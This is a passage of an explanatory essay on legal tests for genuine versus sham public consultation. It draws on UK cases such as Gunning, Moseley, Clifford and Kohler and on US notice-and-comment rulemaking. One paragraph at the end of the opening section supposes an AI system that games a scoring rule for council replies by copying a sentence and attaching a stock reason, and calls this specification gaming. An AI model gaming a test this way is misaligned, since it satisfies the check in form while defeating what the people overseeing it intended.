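# Legal tests for genuine rather than sham public consultation

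## What public consultation is for and how it can be a sham

In a public consultation, a deciding body asks outsiders for their views on a proposal before it makes a decision. For example, a council that wants to close two schools writes to the parents first, and a government planning more airport capacity publishes its options and invites replies. Consultation differs from a referendum because the body still makes the decision and may go ahead even if most respondents object. It also differs from a trial. In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court relied on an earlier ruling, *Coughlan*, about the closure of a home for disabled people. Under that ruling, an authority need not publicise every submission or, as a rule, disclose all its advice, but it must tell people what it proposes and why, in enough detail for them to respond intelligently.

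The body that consults the public also makes the final decision, so nobody can tell from the decision alone whether the consultation mattered. A sham consultation follows the usual steps (a published document, a deadline, a summary of the replies) but has no real chance of influencing the decision. Courts in several countries have had to decide how to recognise one, and lawyers disagree about what a court should examine.

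### Three purposes

The UK Supreme Court named three purposes of consultation in *Moseley*, a dispute over a London council's scheme for council tax relief. Lord Wilson took the first two from an earlier case on parole hearings. Consultation tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and others test it. It also spares people the sense of injustice they would feel if a public body decided their affairs without hearing them. The third purpose is to give people a say in public decisions, which reflects what he called "the democratic principle at the heart of our society". He thought this purpose especially relevant when a council is making a scheme for every inhabitant of a borough, rather than deciding whether to close a particular care home.

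Lord Reed agreed with the result but based his reasoning almost entirely on participation. In his view, the common law's duty of fairness protects individuals whose legal interests a decision may harm, and a local finance scheme that affects all residents is very different from such a decision. He inferred that Parliament required consultation in such a case so that the public could take part. The two remaining judges saw very little difference between these positions and agreed with both.

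The purpose of consultation affects what counts as a sham. If the purpose is to inform the decision-maker, the question is whether officials could learn from the replies. If it is to prevent a sense of injustice, a skilfully staged exercise can work well until the participants find out it was staged. Participation is harder to fake, because consultees must understand the choice well enough to say something useful about it.

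American scholars list partly different purposes. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, argues that the duty to answer comments makes agencies better informed and more careful, and promotes public trust. He also holds that US rulemaking procedure is generally not designed to secure fairness to individuals. He reports the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's doubts about equal democratic participation. Weinberg argued that much of the work of framing a rule happens in discussions the general public cannot join, and that officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants.

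### When UK law requires consultation

UK public bodies have no general duty to consult. The High Court's *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014) gives the practical reason: government "would grind to a halt" if every decision-maker had to consult everyone a decision might affect. The case arose after archaeologists found the remains of King Richard III under a Leicester car park in 2012. A company set up by one of his sixteenth great-nephews objected to the plan to rebury him in that city and argued, among other things, that the authorities had a duty to consult. Consulting all the king's relatives would have been impractical, since some estimates put his living collateral descendants at well over ten million.

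The judges identified four circumstances in which a duty does arise:

- A statute imposes it. The statute then tends to define the subject of the consultation and the people whom the body must consult.
- The public body has promised to consult.
- The body has an established practice of consulting on decisions of that sort.
- Failure to consult would lead to conspicuous unfairness, which the judges confined to exceptional cases.

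The three routes that do not depend on statute are narrow. Kumar-Banerjee (2026) explains in *Policy Squared?* that a promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of any relevant qualification, and a practice must be so well established that it amounts to a promise. Even then, the claimant must show that breaking the promise would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. It remains unclear what makes unfairness "conspicuous". Richard III's relatives had neither a practice nor a promise to rely on. The Ministry of Justice had never held a public consultation on an exhumation licence, and nobody had promised to follow the museum guidance on which the company relied.

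This caution reflects judges' worry about exceeding their own role. A public body needs to know the limits of its duty to consult in advance, and a court that set those limits case by case would be legislating. A law-firm commentary published on Mondaq in September 2026 still treats *Plantagenet Alliance* as the leading authority, although the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026) tells departments to consider each case afresh, even where they promised to consult or used to do so.

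In *Moseley*, Lord Wilson held that the common-law duty of fairness shapes how a body must consult, whatever the source of its duty to consult. Lord Reed put more weight on the particular statute, because duties to consult differ so much. Some are owed to a short list of named bodies and others to the public at large, and some arise only after the authority has settled on a proposal. He therefore warned against a "mechanistic approach".

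### Notice and comment in the United States

US federal law starts from the opposite end, with a general duty and a list of exceptions. When a federal agency makes a binding rule it must normally follow notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress laid down in 1946 in the Administrative Procedure Act. The steps stand in section 553 of the title of the U.S. Code headed *Government Organization and Employees*:

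1. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice gives the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or substance or a description of the subjects and issues. Since 2023 it must also give the web address of a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.
2. The agency gives interested persons an opportunity to submit written data, views or arguments. It may hear them orally as well, but need not.
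3. After considering the relevant material, the agency adopts the rule and includes in it a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose.
4. The agency publishes the rule at least thirty days before it takes effect.

The exceptions are broad, covering military and foreign affairs, agency personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. Notice and comment are also not required for general statements of policy or for rules that only interpret existing law. An agency may skip them for "good cause" if it finds them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and explains why.

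The text of section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, since the thirty days in the last step run from publication of the finished rule. It also does not tell agencies to answer comments. Judges added that duty. For decades they treated a reply to important comments as part of reasoned decision-making, and in 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court turned the practice into a procedural rule in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Levin points out that an agency can consider a comment without writing a reply, but he still finds the duty persuasive as a way to make sure that agencies consider comments.

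In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court barred courts from imposing procedural duties that have no basis in a statute or regulation. It applied that bar in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, the justices threw out a lower court's requirement that agencies go through notice and comment before significantly revising an interpretive rule, because it went beyond the Administrative Procedure Act's maximum procedural requirements. However, the same opinion endorsed another judge-made addition to the Act.

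### What a court may ask

Most disputes about consultation reach a court through judicial review, a check on whether a public body acted lawfully. *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide for the public, describes this as a challenge to how a body made its decision, not to whether the conclusion was right. The judge will not substitute their own decision, and a body that loses may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

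Courts are also restrained when reviewing whether a decision-maker gathered enough information. A body must take reasonable steps to inform itself, but the High Court stressed in *Plantagenet Alliance* that judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough to decide, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Courts may also limit the remedy. Ms Moseley won a declaration that the consultation was unlawful, but Lord Wilson thought it disproportionate to order a new one on a scheme that would by then have run for two years.

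American courts ask whether an agency's action was reasoned or, in the words of the Administrative Procedure Act, "arbitrary" and "capricious". They rely mainly on the record, meaning the documents that were before the decision-maker, and are reluctant to look beyond it. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext*, on a 2019 ruling about the census, notes the judges' unwillingness to probe the "mental processes" of administrators.

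A judge may ask whether a duty to consult existed, what the public was told, how long it had to reply, which papers the decision-maker had, and whether the stated reasons are consistent, but may not ask whether the decision was wise. This makes a sham hard to catch, because the charge is that the replies could not have influenced the decision, and a judge has to infer that from documents.

### Four kinds of sham

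The cases suggest four ways a consultation can be empty. This grouping is provisional, since no statute or judgment lists them.

A consultation is most plainly a sham when the public body has already made the decision. UK Human Rights Blog's *Backing just one horse in a consultation process can be unfair* (2014) describes an authority whose mind is so made up that it is "just going through the motions". For example, a council might sign a contract to demolish a library and then ask residents whether the library should close. An authority may, however, have a preferred option and lawfully consult on that option alone, though fairness sometimes requires it to mention the alternatives it has rejected.

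A consultation can also fail because the body misleads people or gives them too little time. In *Moseley*, the council's consultation document implied that a cut in central funding made a cut in tax relief inevitable, when the council had other choices. Officials can mislead people this way in good faith if they have stopped seeing the alternatives themselves. How much time people need depends on the circumstances. The commentary on Mondaq cites a 2026 case in which the court accepted a four-day consultation because the matter was genuinely urgent.

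A consultation can also be a sham because the people with power to decide never consider the responses. In *Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), which Levin quotes, a US appeals court said the agency had left "vital questions" from the comments "completely unanswered". Such silence suggests neglect but doesn't prove it, since officials may have thought hard about a comment they never answered. They may also have written a fluent answer to a comment that played no part in the decision, which is a bigger problem for a court that works from documents.

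Finally, officials may make a decision on other grounds and write reasons to fit it afterwards. The best-known example comes from outside consultation, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had explained a new citizenship question on the census as a response to another department's request for data, supposedly needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to the passages reprinted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), his own department had gone to great lengths to obtain the request, and the only reason he gave seemed "contrived". A consulting body can do much the same by settling on a rule first and then picking out the comments that support it.

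These failures often occur together, but an authority can publish a misleading document with an open mind, or publish an accurate one and allow three months for replies when it has already made up its mind. The failures also differ in how easily an outsider can prove them. A misleading consultation paper is public, so a claimant can show it to the judge. A closed mind can be proved only if someone wrote it down or signed the contract early. Neglected responses and reasons tailored to fit the decision may be harder still to prove, because the authority writes most of the record that would expose them. A consultation is not a sham merely because it changed nothing, since the authority may have considered the replies properly and found them unpersuasive.

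### Meeting a test in form only

The same problem occurs in artificial intelligence. Some AI systems are trained by rewarding outputs that score well, without a programmer writing out each rule. Suppose a council trains one to answer residents' letters and scores each reply on whether it quotes the letter and gives a reason. The council wants replies that engage with what people wrote, but the system can score just as well by copying one sentence from each letter and attaching the same all-purpose reason every time. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means literally meeting a stated requirement while defeating its purpose. Officials do something similar with consultation law when they publish a document, wait out the deadline and file the responses unread. The question is whether anyone can write a legal test for genuine consultation that neither those officials nor a system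 trained to pass it could meet in form alone.

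## First view: judge the timing, the information and the time allowed

On this view, a court should judge whether a consultation was genuine by when it took place, what the public body told people and how long it gave them to reply, rather than by what the decision-maker privately thought.

The main argument for this view is that bad timing, poor information or too short a deadline can prevent replies from influencing the decision, however open-minded the councillors are. If a council has already signed the demolition contract, even the most persuasive letter comes too late. If residents don't know what the council proposes or why, they will argue against the wrong thing or see no reason to write. If the deadline falls before a tenants' association can meet, the association sends nothing.

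Outsiders can also check these conditions, because a consultation paper has a date, a deadline and a text that a claimant can show a judge. Officials check them too, before they act. In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), Mr Justice Calver recorded that civil servants at the Department for Work and Pensions had warned in 2023 that a rushed autumn announcement "would not be compliant with the Gunning principle", but the government went ahead and lost the case.

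### Where the principles came from

The civil servants were referring to a case from 1985. The London borough of Brent had decided to close two schools, and in *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex p Gunning* Mr Justice Hodgson quashed the decision because the council had consulted unlawfully, particularly with the parents. He took his account of a proper consultation from Stephen Sedley, a barrister in the case who later became an appeal judge. Sedley had submitted that a consultation needs four things if it is to have any sensible content:

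1. The body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It gives them adequate time to do so.
4. It conscientiously takes the product of the consultation into account when it decides.

The first three are the outward conditions, while conscientious consideration concerns what the decision-maker does with the replies afterwards.

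The Court of Appeal endorsed the list in a case about a Devon care home and again in *Coughlan*. The UK Supreme Court also endorsed it in *Moseley*, where Lord Wilson found it hard to see how anyone could reject or improve on any of its four requirements. Parliament never enacted them. *Coughlan* also limited the duty to explain a proposal, which may be "quite onerous" but requires only enough explanation to enable an intelligent response.

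### Too late and too early

The formative stage is the period when a proposal exists but the body can still change or drop it. A body can therefore consult too early or too late.

Claimants usually complain that the consultation came too late. Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, used to give each school an overall grade such as "Good" or "Inadequate". After a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death, Ofsted began to replace those grades. In February 2025 it opened a twelve-week consultation on a report card that would rate several areas of a school's work on a five-point scale. The National Association of Head Teachers, which wanted written reports with no grades, sued four days after the consultation closed and four months before Ofsted published its conclusions. It argued that the consultation document already contained a decision to use the scale.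 Ofsted replied that the scale was only its preferred option.

In *NAHT v Ofsted* (2025), Mr Justice Saini refused permission for a full hearing because none of the union's six grounds was arguable. The parties had argued at length over the witness evidence, so he treated the documents published at the time as his definitive source, as courts should under the first view. The union then lost an appeal, as Freddie Whittaker reported in *NAHT loses appeal against Ofsted judicial review refusal*.

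*Consultation* (2025), by the barrister James Goudie, quotes a passage of the ruling that explains why a body may consult the public on a definite plan. Without a specific proposal, people's representations would have no focus. A headteacher can argue against five grades if Ofsted says it favours them, but can offer little beyond general opinions if it says only that it is "considering its approach to reporting".

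The same reasoning leaves a gap early in the process. *Eveleigh* (2023) arose from a survey of disabled people that the government ran before it published a national disability strategy. The Court of Appeal held that the survey fell outside the Gunning principles because it put forward no specific proposal. This is reasonable in that ministers can't give reasons for a proposal they haven't formed, and penalising early conversations would discourage them. But it also gives an authority that has half decided on a plan a reason not to disclose it. The authority could ask the public loose questions without having to explain the plan, then announce the policy later as the result of "engagement". Those questions won't satisfy a statute or promise that requires consultation on the policy itself, but where there is no such requirement, the people who answered may never get to comment on the actual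 proposal.

### What Haringey told its residents

The leading case, *Moseley*, concerns the sufficient-reasons condition. Until April 2013, a national scheme gave poorer households in England relief from council tax, the local property tax, and central government reimbursed councils in full. From then on, each council had to devise its own scheme with about 90% of the old funding. The number of claimants in Haringey, in north London, was rising, so officials there expected a shortfall of 17–18%. The law also required the council to protect pensioners, so if the other claimants bore the whole shortfall, they would lose 18–22% of their support.

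Haringey published a draft scheme along these lines on 29 August 2012. It put the consultation online for all residents and delivered printed copies by hand to the 36,000 households that received the benefit, about a third of the borough. Each household got a covering letter, an information booklet with a questionnaire, and a freepost envelope. They had until 19 November to reply. Both sides accepted that the council had consulted the right people.

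The loss of government money did not have to reduce support for claimants, but the letter and booklet implied that it did. The letter described the loss and continued, in bold type, "This means that" a local scheme would directly affect the help given to claimants below pension age. The booklet drew the same conclusion. Haringey could instead have raised council tax, cut other services or drawn on its reserves, which stood at £76.8 million in March 2012. In a July report to the council's cabinet, an official had considered absorbing the shortfall but rejected the idea because it would mean cutting services. The council told residents none of this. In its questionnaire, it asked them whether all working-age claimants should share the reduction equally, and whether some groups should keep their support at the expense of the rest. The questionnaire had a space for other comments on the draft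 scheme, but no question about whether claimants should bear the shortfall at all.

One respondent, the anti-poverty campaigner Reverend Paul Nicolson, wrote in October that the poorest households could not pay. The council replied that it was unclear which group he wanted protected and how it should then make up the shortfall. He pointed out that other councils were absorbing the cut, and wrote that no consultation was taking place "about that central issue".

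The High Court and the Court of Appeal had both upheld the consultation, partly because they thought the alternatives would have been reasonably obvious to residents. Lord Wilson disagreed for several reasons. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned another way to meet the shortfall, which hardly suggests that the options were obvious. Even residents who could think of them would not have known why the council had rejected them, and Lord Wilson himself still didn't know after reading the council's evidence. Residents had also just read a letter that presented the cut in their support as already decided, so they had every reason to think the alternatives irrelevant.

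He also took account of who the residents were, because members of the public, especially poorer ones, need a more specific explanation than, for example, a local authority that the government consults about a new town. The standard of fairness is also higher when a body plans to take away something people already have. Haringey's plan would cut the income of people already living at a basic level, while its more prosperous residents would contribute nothing to the shortfall.

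Lord Wilson required only a brief reference to the other ways of absorbing the shortfall and to the council's reasons for rejecting them. In its consultation paper on a broadly similar scheme, Birmingham told residents that keeping support at the old level would mean raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or some of both, and asked which they would prefer. Haringey's unmentioned options were realistic, since 58% of English councils absorbed at least part of the shortfall in one of these ways. But Lord Wilson did not expect Haringey to start again when the facts changed. In October, with less than five weeks of the consultation left, the government offered a transitional grant to councils that limited the cut in support. Haringey acted lawfully in not reopening the consultation to mention it.

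The council exempted disabled people from the cut partly because of the consultation replies, so Haringey would have passed a test that required only some visible effect. Residents had a real chance to influence how the council shared out the loss among claimants, but the council had told them it was settled that claimants would bear it, so they had almost no chance to change that. Lord Reed concluded that "there was no consultation on the fundamental basis of the scheme".

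### Fairness or the purpose of the statute

Lord Wilson and Lord Reed both held that Haringey should have mentioned the alternatives, but for different reasons. Lord Wilson asked what fairness demanded of a council dealing with these particular people. Lord Reed started from the public participation he thought Parliament wanted, and concluded that ordinary residents would need an outline of the realistic alternatives and the main reasons for the draft scheme.

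In other cases the two approaches could lead to different results. On Lord Wilson's reasoning, the duty becomes more demanding as the people consulted become more vulnerable and have more to lose. Lord Reed thought much depends on the statute and on the question the authority is asking. He gave the example of a proposal to close a particular courthouse, which people could comment on sensibly without being told about the options the government had rejected.

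Both approaches had majority support, so counting the judges doesn't settle which prevails. Lord Kerr agreed with Lord Wilson's reasoning from fairness, and Lady Hale and Lord Clarke agreed with both that and Lord Reed's reasoning from the statute. Four of the five judges therefore supported the first approach and three supported the second. Lady Hale and Lord Clarke combined them by saying that the statute's aim was participation and that, to achieve it, the council had to act fairly by taking the steps Lord Reed described. On facts like Haringey's, a later court can start from either judgment and reach the same result.

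Steve Broach, in his note *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey* (2014), asked what would happen on different facts, such as a consultation of commercial specialists that no statute requires. Broach, who had been junior counsel for an earlier claimant in the case, read Lord Wilson's judgment generously, as requiring most consultations to mention at least the gist of every potential option. Shortly before, the Court of Appeal had held in a case about the London Metal Exchange that there is no such general duty. Lord Wilson was more cautious than Broach, writing that fairness will "sometimes" require consultation on discarded options and "may" require a passing reference to them.

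Fairness seems to have prevailed in at least one prominent case since. When setting out the law in *Clifford*, Mr Justice Calver quoted Lord Wilson's account at length and treated the question as one of common-law fairness.

### A misleading account of the purpose

Ellen Clifford, a disabled campaigner, challenged a 2023 consultation on the Work Capability Assessment, which decides whether a person on benefits must look for work. People in the most protected group do not have to work or prepare for work, and at the time they received an extra £390.06 a month. The government proposed to tighten the criteria for that group and told the public that the changes would help people towards work and reflect the spread of home working.

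The consultation documents omitted two important facts: many people would lose the £390, and work-related activity that was currently voluntary would become compulsory for them. In the main paper, a careful reader could work out the loss from a phrase about an "additional amount of benefit" and a table of rates in an annex. The simplified "Easy Read" version, which the department had produced for people with learning disabilities among others, had no such annex. Its section on people whose health might be endangered by work-related activity included a promise that the government would not force people to get ready for work or take away their money if they did not. Calver found that this gave a misleading impression of the proposals, which could do both.

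The documents also gave an incomplete reason. In internal papers from June 2023, officials described the aim as reducing both economic inactivity and benefit spending, and wrote that they needed evidence to establish "a rationale beyond cost-savings". A senior official testified that the savings were a secondary benefit, but the judge preferred what officials had written at the time and found that saving money was at least an equal motive. According to later figures, which the government did not appear to dispute, the final package would leave about 424,000 people a year with lower benefits. The department expected about 15,000 more people to find jobs, out of the 457,000 who faced lower benefits or new work requirements.

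Earlier cases had established that a public body must reveal its true reasons and the factors likely to be of substantial importance to its decision, because people respond to the reasons they are given. For example, people who believe a proposal is meant to help disabled people into work will write about training and transport. If they know it is also meant to save money, they can ask whether the saving is worth the hardship, or whether the government could find it elsewhere.

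Government counsel argued that none of the 1,348 responses showed any misunderstanding. The judge thought this was wrong on the facts and flawed in its reasoning. A person who wrongly believes that a proposal will help them may see no need to reply, so nobody will learn that the document misled them. The same flaw affects any attempt to judge a consultation by its replies, because the people it failed most badly may not have replied.

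Ms Clifford also complained that the department had published no estimates of the effect on jobs, spending or disabled people, but the judge rejected this. The consultation paper contained so many combinations of options that modelling them all would have been a very large task, and at the formative stage the department had to explain only what it proposed and why.

### Enough time, but not ample time

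No general rule sets how many weeks a consultation must last. A judge in a 1986 case said that sufficient time need not be ample, but must be enough for the consultation to serve its purpose. Two recent rulings show how widely the time required can vary.

In *Clifford* the judge found a consultation of just under eight weeks too short, and would have declared it unlawful on that ground alone. The people affected included some with cognitive impairments and some at risk of suicide, and charities said they could not reach their members in time. The proposals also came as a surprise, because six months earlier the government had published a plan to abolish the assessment altogether. It was also already consulting disabled people on something else. The government hurried mainly because it wanted to count the savings in its Autumn Statement of 22 November 2023, even though no change could take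 effect before 2025 and its own officials had recommended waiting until the spring.

In *Gatwick Airport Limited -v- Secretary of State for Transport* (2026), Mr Justice Johnson accepted that a four-day consultation was long enough. Airlines risk losing their take-off and landing slots at busy airports if they underuse them. After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, the government proposed to let airlines hand some slots back without penalty. Gatwick objected, partly because of the length of the consultation. Landmark Chambers' *High Court dismisses Gatwick challenge to aircraft slots alleviation measure* (2026), an account from the chambers of the barrister who represented the government, reprints the main reasoning.

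The judge worked backwards from 23 June, when the government's power to make the regulations would lapse. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve a draft first, and they were about to go into recess, so ministers had to lay the draft before 19 May. Gatwick had not shown that the consultation could realistically have started much before 5 May. That left two weeks to ask the questions, read the answers and adjust the draft. The consultees were airlines, airports and the body that allocates slots, all of which knew the rules and had seen similar relief during the Covid pandemic. The measure would last twelve months and affect at most 10% of slots, and the government was asking only for high-level information.

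Together, the two cases show that applying the adequate-time condition takes more than counting days. The judge must also decide what the consultees needed and whether the deadline was unavoidable or set for the body's own convenience. A body that invented an emergency would presumably fail the condition, though the claimant would have to prove that the emergency was invented.

### How badly must it go wrong?

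A consultation can fall short of good practice and still be lawful. Calver called the claimant's task "a substantial hurdle" and repeated Lord Justice Sullivan's remark in *Baird* (2011) that a finding of unlawfulness is likely to rest on something having gone "clearly and radically wrong". Judges worry about hindsight, since anyone can think of a better question or a longer deadline once a consultation is over. Johnson took the same approach in *Gatwick*, asking whether the consultation, as a whole and in its context, was so flawed that the resulting decision was unlawful.

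It is doubtful how much legal weight the phrase should carry. Broach noted that it does not appear in *Moseley*, where he understood the Supreme Court to have asked simply whether the authority had done what fairness required. Sullivan's remark also reads more like a forecast of what judges will usually find than an extra requirement. But courts still quote it more than ten years after *Moseley*, and a claimant would be unwise to ignore it. In practice, it makes a poor consultation less likely to be found unlawful. An authority can survive a challenge despite a thin explanation and a tight deadline, provided that neither is bad enough.

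Judges decide for themselves whether a consultation was fair, whereas on the merits of a policy they ask only whether the authority's view was reasonable.

### The body that has already decided

The main objection to the first view is that a body with a closed mind can meet all three conditions. Suppose a council's leaders privately decide in January to close a library, but sign nothing. In March they publish an accurate paper that sets out the alternatives and the reasons against each, and they give residents twelve weeks to respond. The timing, the information and the time allowed all look right, and the council closes the library in September as planned.

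*Clifford* shows how officials might stage such an exercise. An August 2023 email recorded the Work and Pensions Secretary's comments on whether to consult on abolishing one of the health-risk criteria or only on amending it. The email suggested including abolition, the harsher option, because ministers could still settle for amendment. That way "we can say we have listened to views in the consultation" and appear to take a middle way if the reception was bad. The government later announced that it would amend the criterion. The published documents would look the same whether the replies persuaded ministers or ministers followed the email.

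Defenders of the first view can answer that the conditions are necessary but not meant to be sufficient. Failing one shows that influence was blocked or badly impaired, while meeting all three shows only that influence was possible. Courts need such a test even if they also need another, just as a fair trial requires notice of the charge as well as an impartial judge. Meeting the conditions also puts an insincere body at a disadvantage. A council that has honestly set out the alternatives has given its opponents the material for their best replies, and it will have to reject those replies in public.

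The answer is sound, but it loses some of the view's appeal because it relies on facts that outsiders can't check. An outsider can read the stated reason in a consultation paper but can't tell from the paper whether it is the real one. The department disclosed the August email only after Ms Clifford applied to the court for it, and the finding about the true purpose of the reforms rested on internal papers that no ordinary consultee could have seen. The formative stage raises a similar difficulty, because an outsider can see a signed contract but can't see whether the decision-maker has already made up its mind. In *NAHT v Ofsted*, Saini accepted that the requirement of a formative stage is closely connected to the requirement of conscientious consideration.

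## Second view: judge whether the decision-maker's mind was open

The council leaders who privately decide in January to close a library can pass the first view's test, so supporters of a second view want courts to ask whether the decision-makers took in the public's replies. They also want courts to ask whether anything in those replies could have changed the decision-makers' minds.

In English law, whether the decision-maker's mind was open falls mainly under the fourth Gunning principle, conscientious consideration. A chance to persuade is worthless if the decision-maker never hears the argument or has resolved to ignore it. Officials also tend to put their effort into what a court will check. Levin reports Weinberg's point that bureaucrats often have their own agendas, and may care what ordinary citizens want only enough to write replies that will survive in court. If judges check only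 the outward steps of a consultation, such officials have little reason to do more.

### What the decision-maker must do with the replies

A public body must consider the replies to a consultation, but it may then reject all of them. English law doesn't generally require it to answer each point either. In *Stephenson v Secretary of State for Housing and Communities and Local Government* (2019), a case about fracking, the claimant argued for a stricter duty based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions. The official guide to the treaty advises that an authority should be able to give substantive reasons for rejecting a particular comment. Mr Justice Dove did not decide the treaty argument because he had already found the consultation unlawful under ordinary English principles.

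It is harder to say who must consider the replies. When thousands arrive, officials log, sort and summarise them, and the minister reads the summary at best. *Transport Action Network Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2025), a challenge to the national policy on major roads and railways, describes a typical set of papers. In February 2024 officials sent ministers a short paper asking them to approve changes to the policy after a consultation. The government's response to the people who had replied was one of its fifteen annexes.

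Dove traced the rule on summaries to *Peko-Wallsend*, a 1986 Australian case about an Aboriginal land claim. Justice Brennan held that a minister may rely on a department's summary and need not know every detail. But the minister must know the salient facts, meaning those so important that the matter could not be properly considered without them. If officials leave one out, the decision cannot be defended on the ground that the minister did not know it.

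The English Court of Appeal took the same view in a case brought by the National Association of Health Stores. The government argued that a minister could be treated as knowing whatever the advising officials knew. Lord Justice Sedley, who drew up the four Gunning requirements when he was a barrister, replied that this would turn the adviser into the decision-maker. He called it "the law according to Sir Humphrey Appleby", after the civil servant who manages his minister in the television comedy *Yes Minister*.

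The rule can make a consultation unlawful even when the project is very large. In 2013 Mr Justice Ouseley reviewed the government's consultation on compensation for people whose property the planned HS2 railway would blight. He found that the government had in reality "just brushed aside" a campaign group's detailed response, which made the consultation so unfair as to be unlawful.

### Leaning one way and having decided

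Lawyers distinguish predetermination, which means having a closed mind before the decision, from predisposition, which means leaning one way. A body that consults on a preferred option is predisposed, which is lawful. In the Ofsted ruling, in a passage that Goudie reprints, Mr Justice Saini drew a "red line" that the body must not have closed its mind to any changes. The barristers' chambers 11KBW describes a 2024 case about the West Midlands police and crime commissioner in which Mr Justice Swift considered whether there was a real possibility of predetermination, as distinct from predisposition.

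Parliament has protected local politicians who make their leanings known. Under section 25 of the Localism Act 2011, a court may not find that a councillor had a closed mind, or appeared to have one, just because the councillor had earlier done something that indicated a view on the matter. A candidate can therefore campaign against a bypass, win the seat and vote on the bypass. Because of the word "just", a claimant can still succeed with other evidence, such as a message in which the councillor promises a developer that no objection will make any difference. The section covers only members of local authorities, so the general law still applies to ministers and officials.

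The distinction makes democratic sense, since voters choose politicians for their opinions, but it is hard to apply. When the replies are weak, a minister who is almost certain of a policy will behave much like one who is entirely certain. They differ only in how they would have responded to a strong reply, and a court usually has to guess what that response would have been.

### Wimbledon police station

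In July 2017 the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which oversees London's main police force, published a single document asking Londoners about both the future of public contact with the police and the closure or relocation of 37 police front counters. The Consultation Institute, a body for people who run consultations, criticised the exercise heavily, asking in a headline whether it was the worst consultation of the year. According to the institute's briefing, reprinted in part in East Devon Watch's *Very important case law on consultation* (2018), the Mayor's Office issued revised questions three weeks after the launch. It decided on the closures in October.

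Paul Kohler, a legal academic, lived near one of the threatened stations. Four men had attacked him at home in 2014, and he believes he survived only because officers from Wimbledon reached him within eight minutes of his daughter's emergency call. He answered the consultation on behalf of the local Liberal Democrats, arguing among other things that Wimbledon should not close until someone had evaluated the new technology that was supposed to make front counters less necessary.

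Two High Court judges, Lord Justice Lindblom and Mr Justice Lewis, found in *Kohler* (2018), in reasoning Dove quotes in *Stephenson*, that the deputy mayor had not addressed this argument when she made the decision. Officials had left the argument out of their summary of the responses, and the judges could not be satisfied that she had read the submission herself. The evidence about her meeting referred to the feedback in general terms and showed that she had discussed three alternative sites in the area, but it did not show that anyone had raised the proposal to wait. The judges called the omission "a clear error of law".

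The Mayor's Office lost because it had no evidence that the deputy mayor had read the letter or heard its main point from someone else, even though nobody proved that she hadn't read it. This makes conscientious consideration easier to enforce, since a claimant can rely on a gap in the written record and doesn't need an admission. It also means that the court was partly testing the office's record-keeping.

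The victory was narrow, as the judges quashed only the Wimbledon decision and upheld the other 36. Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules* reports that they thought the consultation document unsatisfactory in content and structure, and the summary of responses inadequate, but found no general failure to consider the replies. Kohler's solicitors pointed out that the argument about technology could have applied to other stations, but the court had no evidence that anyone had raised it for them. The judges also did not find that the deputy mayor had made up her mind in advance. The fault in *Kohler* was neglect, which does not show that an official was insincere, since overwork can also cause it.

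The Consultation Institute at first called the ruling a "game-changer". It expected campaigners to write responses that were hard to summarise and to demand assurances that decision-makers had read them. In *Further reflections on the Kohler v MOPAC case*, it was less sure, and accepted that later courts might treat the case as an outlier because its facts were untypical. The ruling also gave Wimbledon no lasting protection. According to the Liberal Democrats' *Mayor of London given ultimatum on Wimbledon Police Station*, the Mayor's office did not intend to consult again before deciding afresh. The party's *Wimbledon MP* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the Mayor had decided to close the front counters at both Wimbledon and Mitcham.

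### The fracking paragraph

*Stephenson* is closer to a case of a truly closed mind. Claire Stephenson sued on behalf of Talk Fracking, a group that campaigns on the dangers of fracking (extracting gas by fracturing underground rock). She challenged one paragraph of the National Planning Policy Framework, the government's planning policy for England. Under that paragraph, local authorities were to recognise the benefits of onshore oil and gas, including fracking, and adopt policies to help companies explore for and extract oil and gas.

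The government had first announced its support in a ministerial statement in 2015, without consulting anyone. The statement relied on a 2013 report that put the climate impact of shale gas well below that of coal. Critics later argued that the report used poor data because ground measurements had missed much of the gas that escapes from wells, and that newer studies using aircraft had found more. When objectors tried to raise the state of the science at planning appeals in Lancashire in 2016, the inspector said this was a matter for national policy, and the government agreed.

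In March 2018, as part of a review of national policy, the government published a complete draft of the new framework and said the consultation was open to everyone. In question 37 it asked for comments on the policy changes in the minerals chapter "or on any other aspects of the text". Talk Fracking replied that the evidence behind the 2015 statement was out of date, and linked to a report it had commissioned on the subject. Officials counted 975 responses to the question, and most of those who discussed fracking opposed it in principle. The government published the final framework in July with the paragraph unchanged, and said in a foreword to its response that it had considered all responses carefully.

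Michael Bingham, who gave evidence for the government, said that officials in the department had not reviewed the detailed evidence on shale gas because they regarded the paragraph as a restatement of settled policy. The person who copied Talk Fracking's response into the department's survey software had left out the footnote with the link to the report. The policy team considered the references to the report but decided that they had little bearing on such a general paragraph, and that assessing the science was neither feasible nor necessary. Officials then told ministers that many respondents objected on environmental and climate grounds, but did not tell them that anyone had challenged the scientific basis of the policy.

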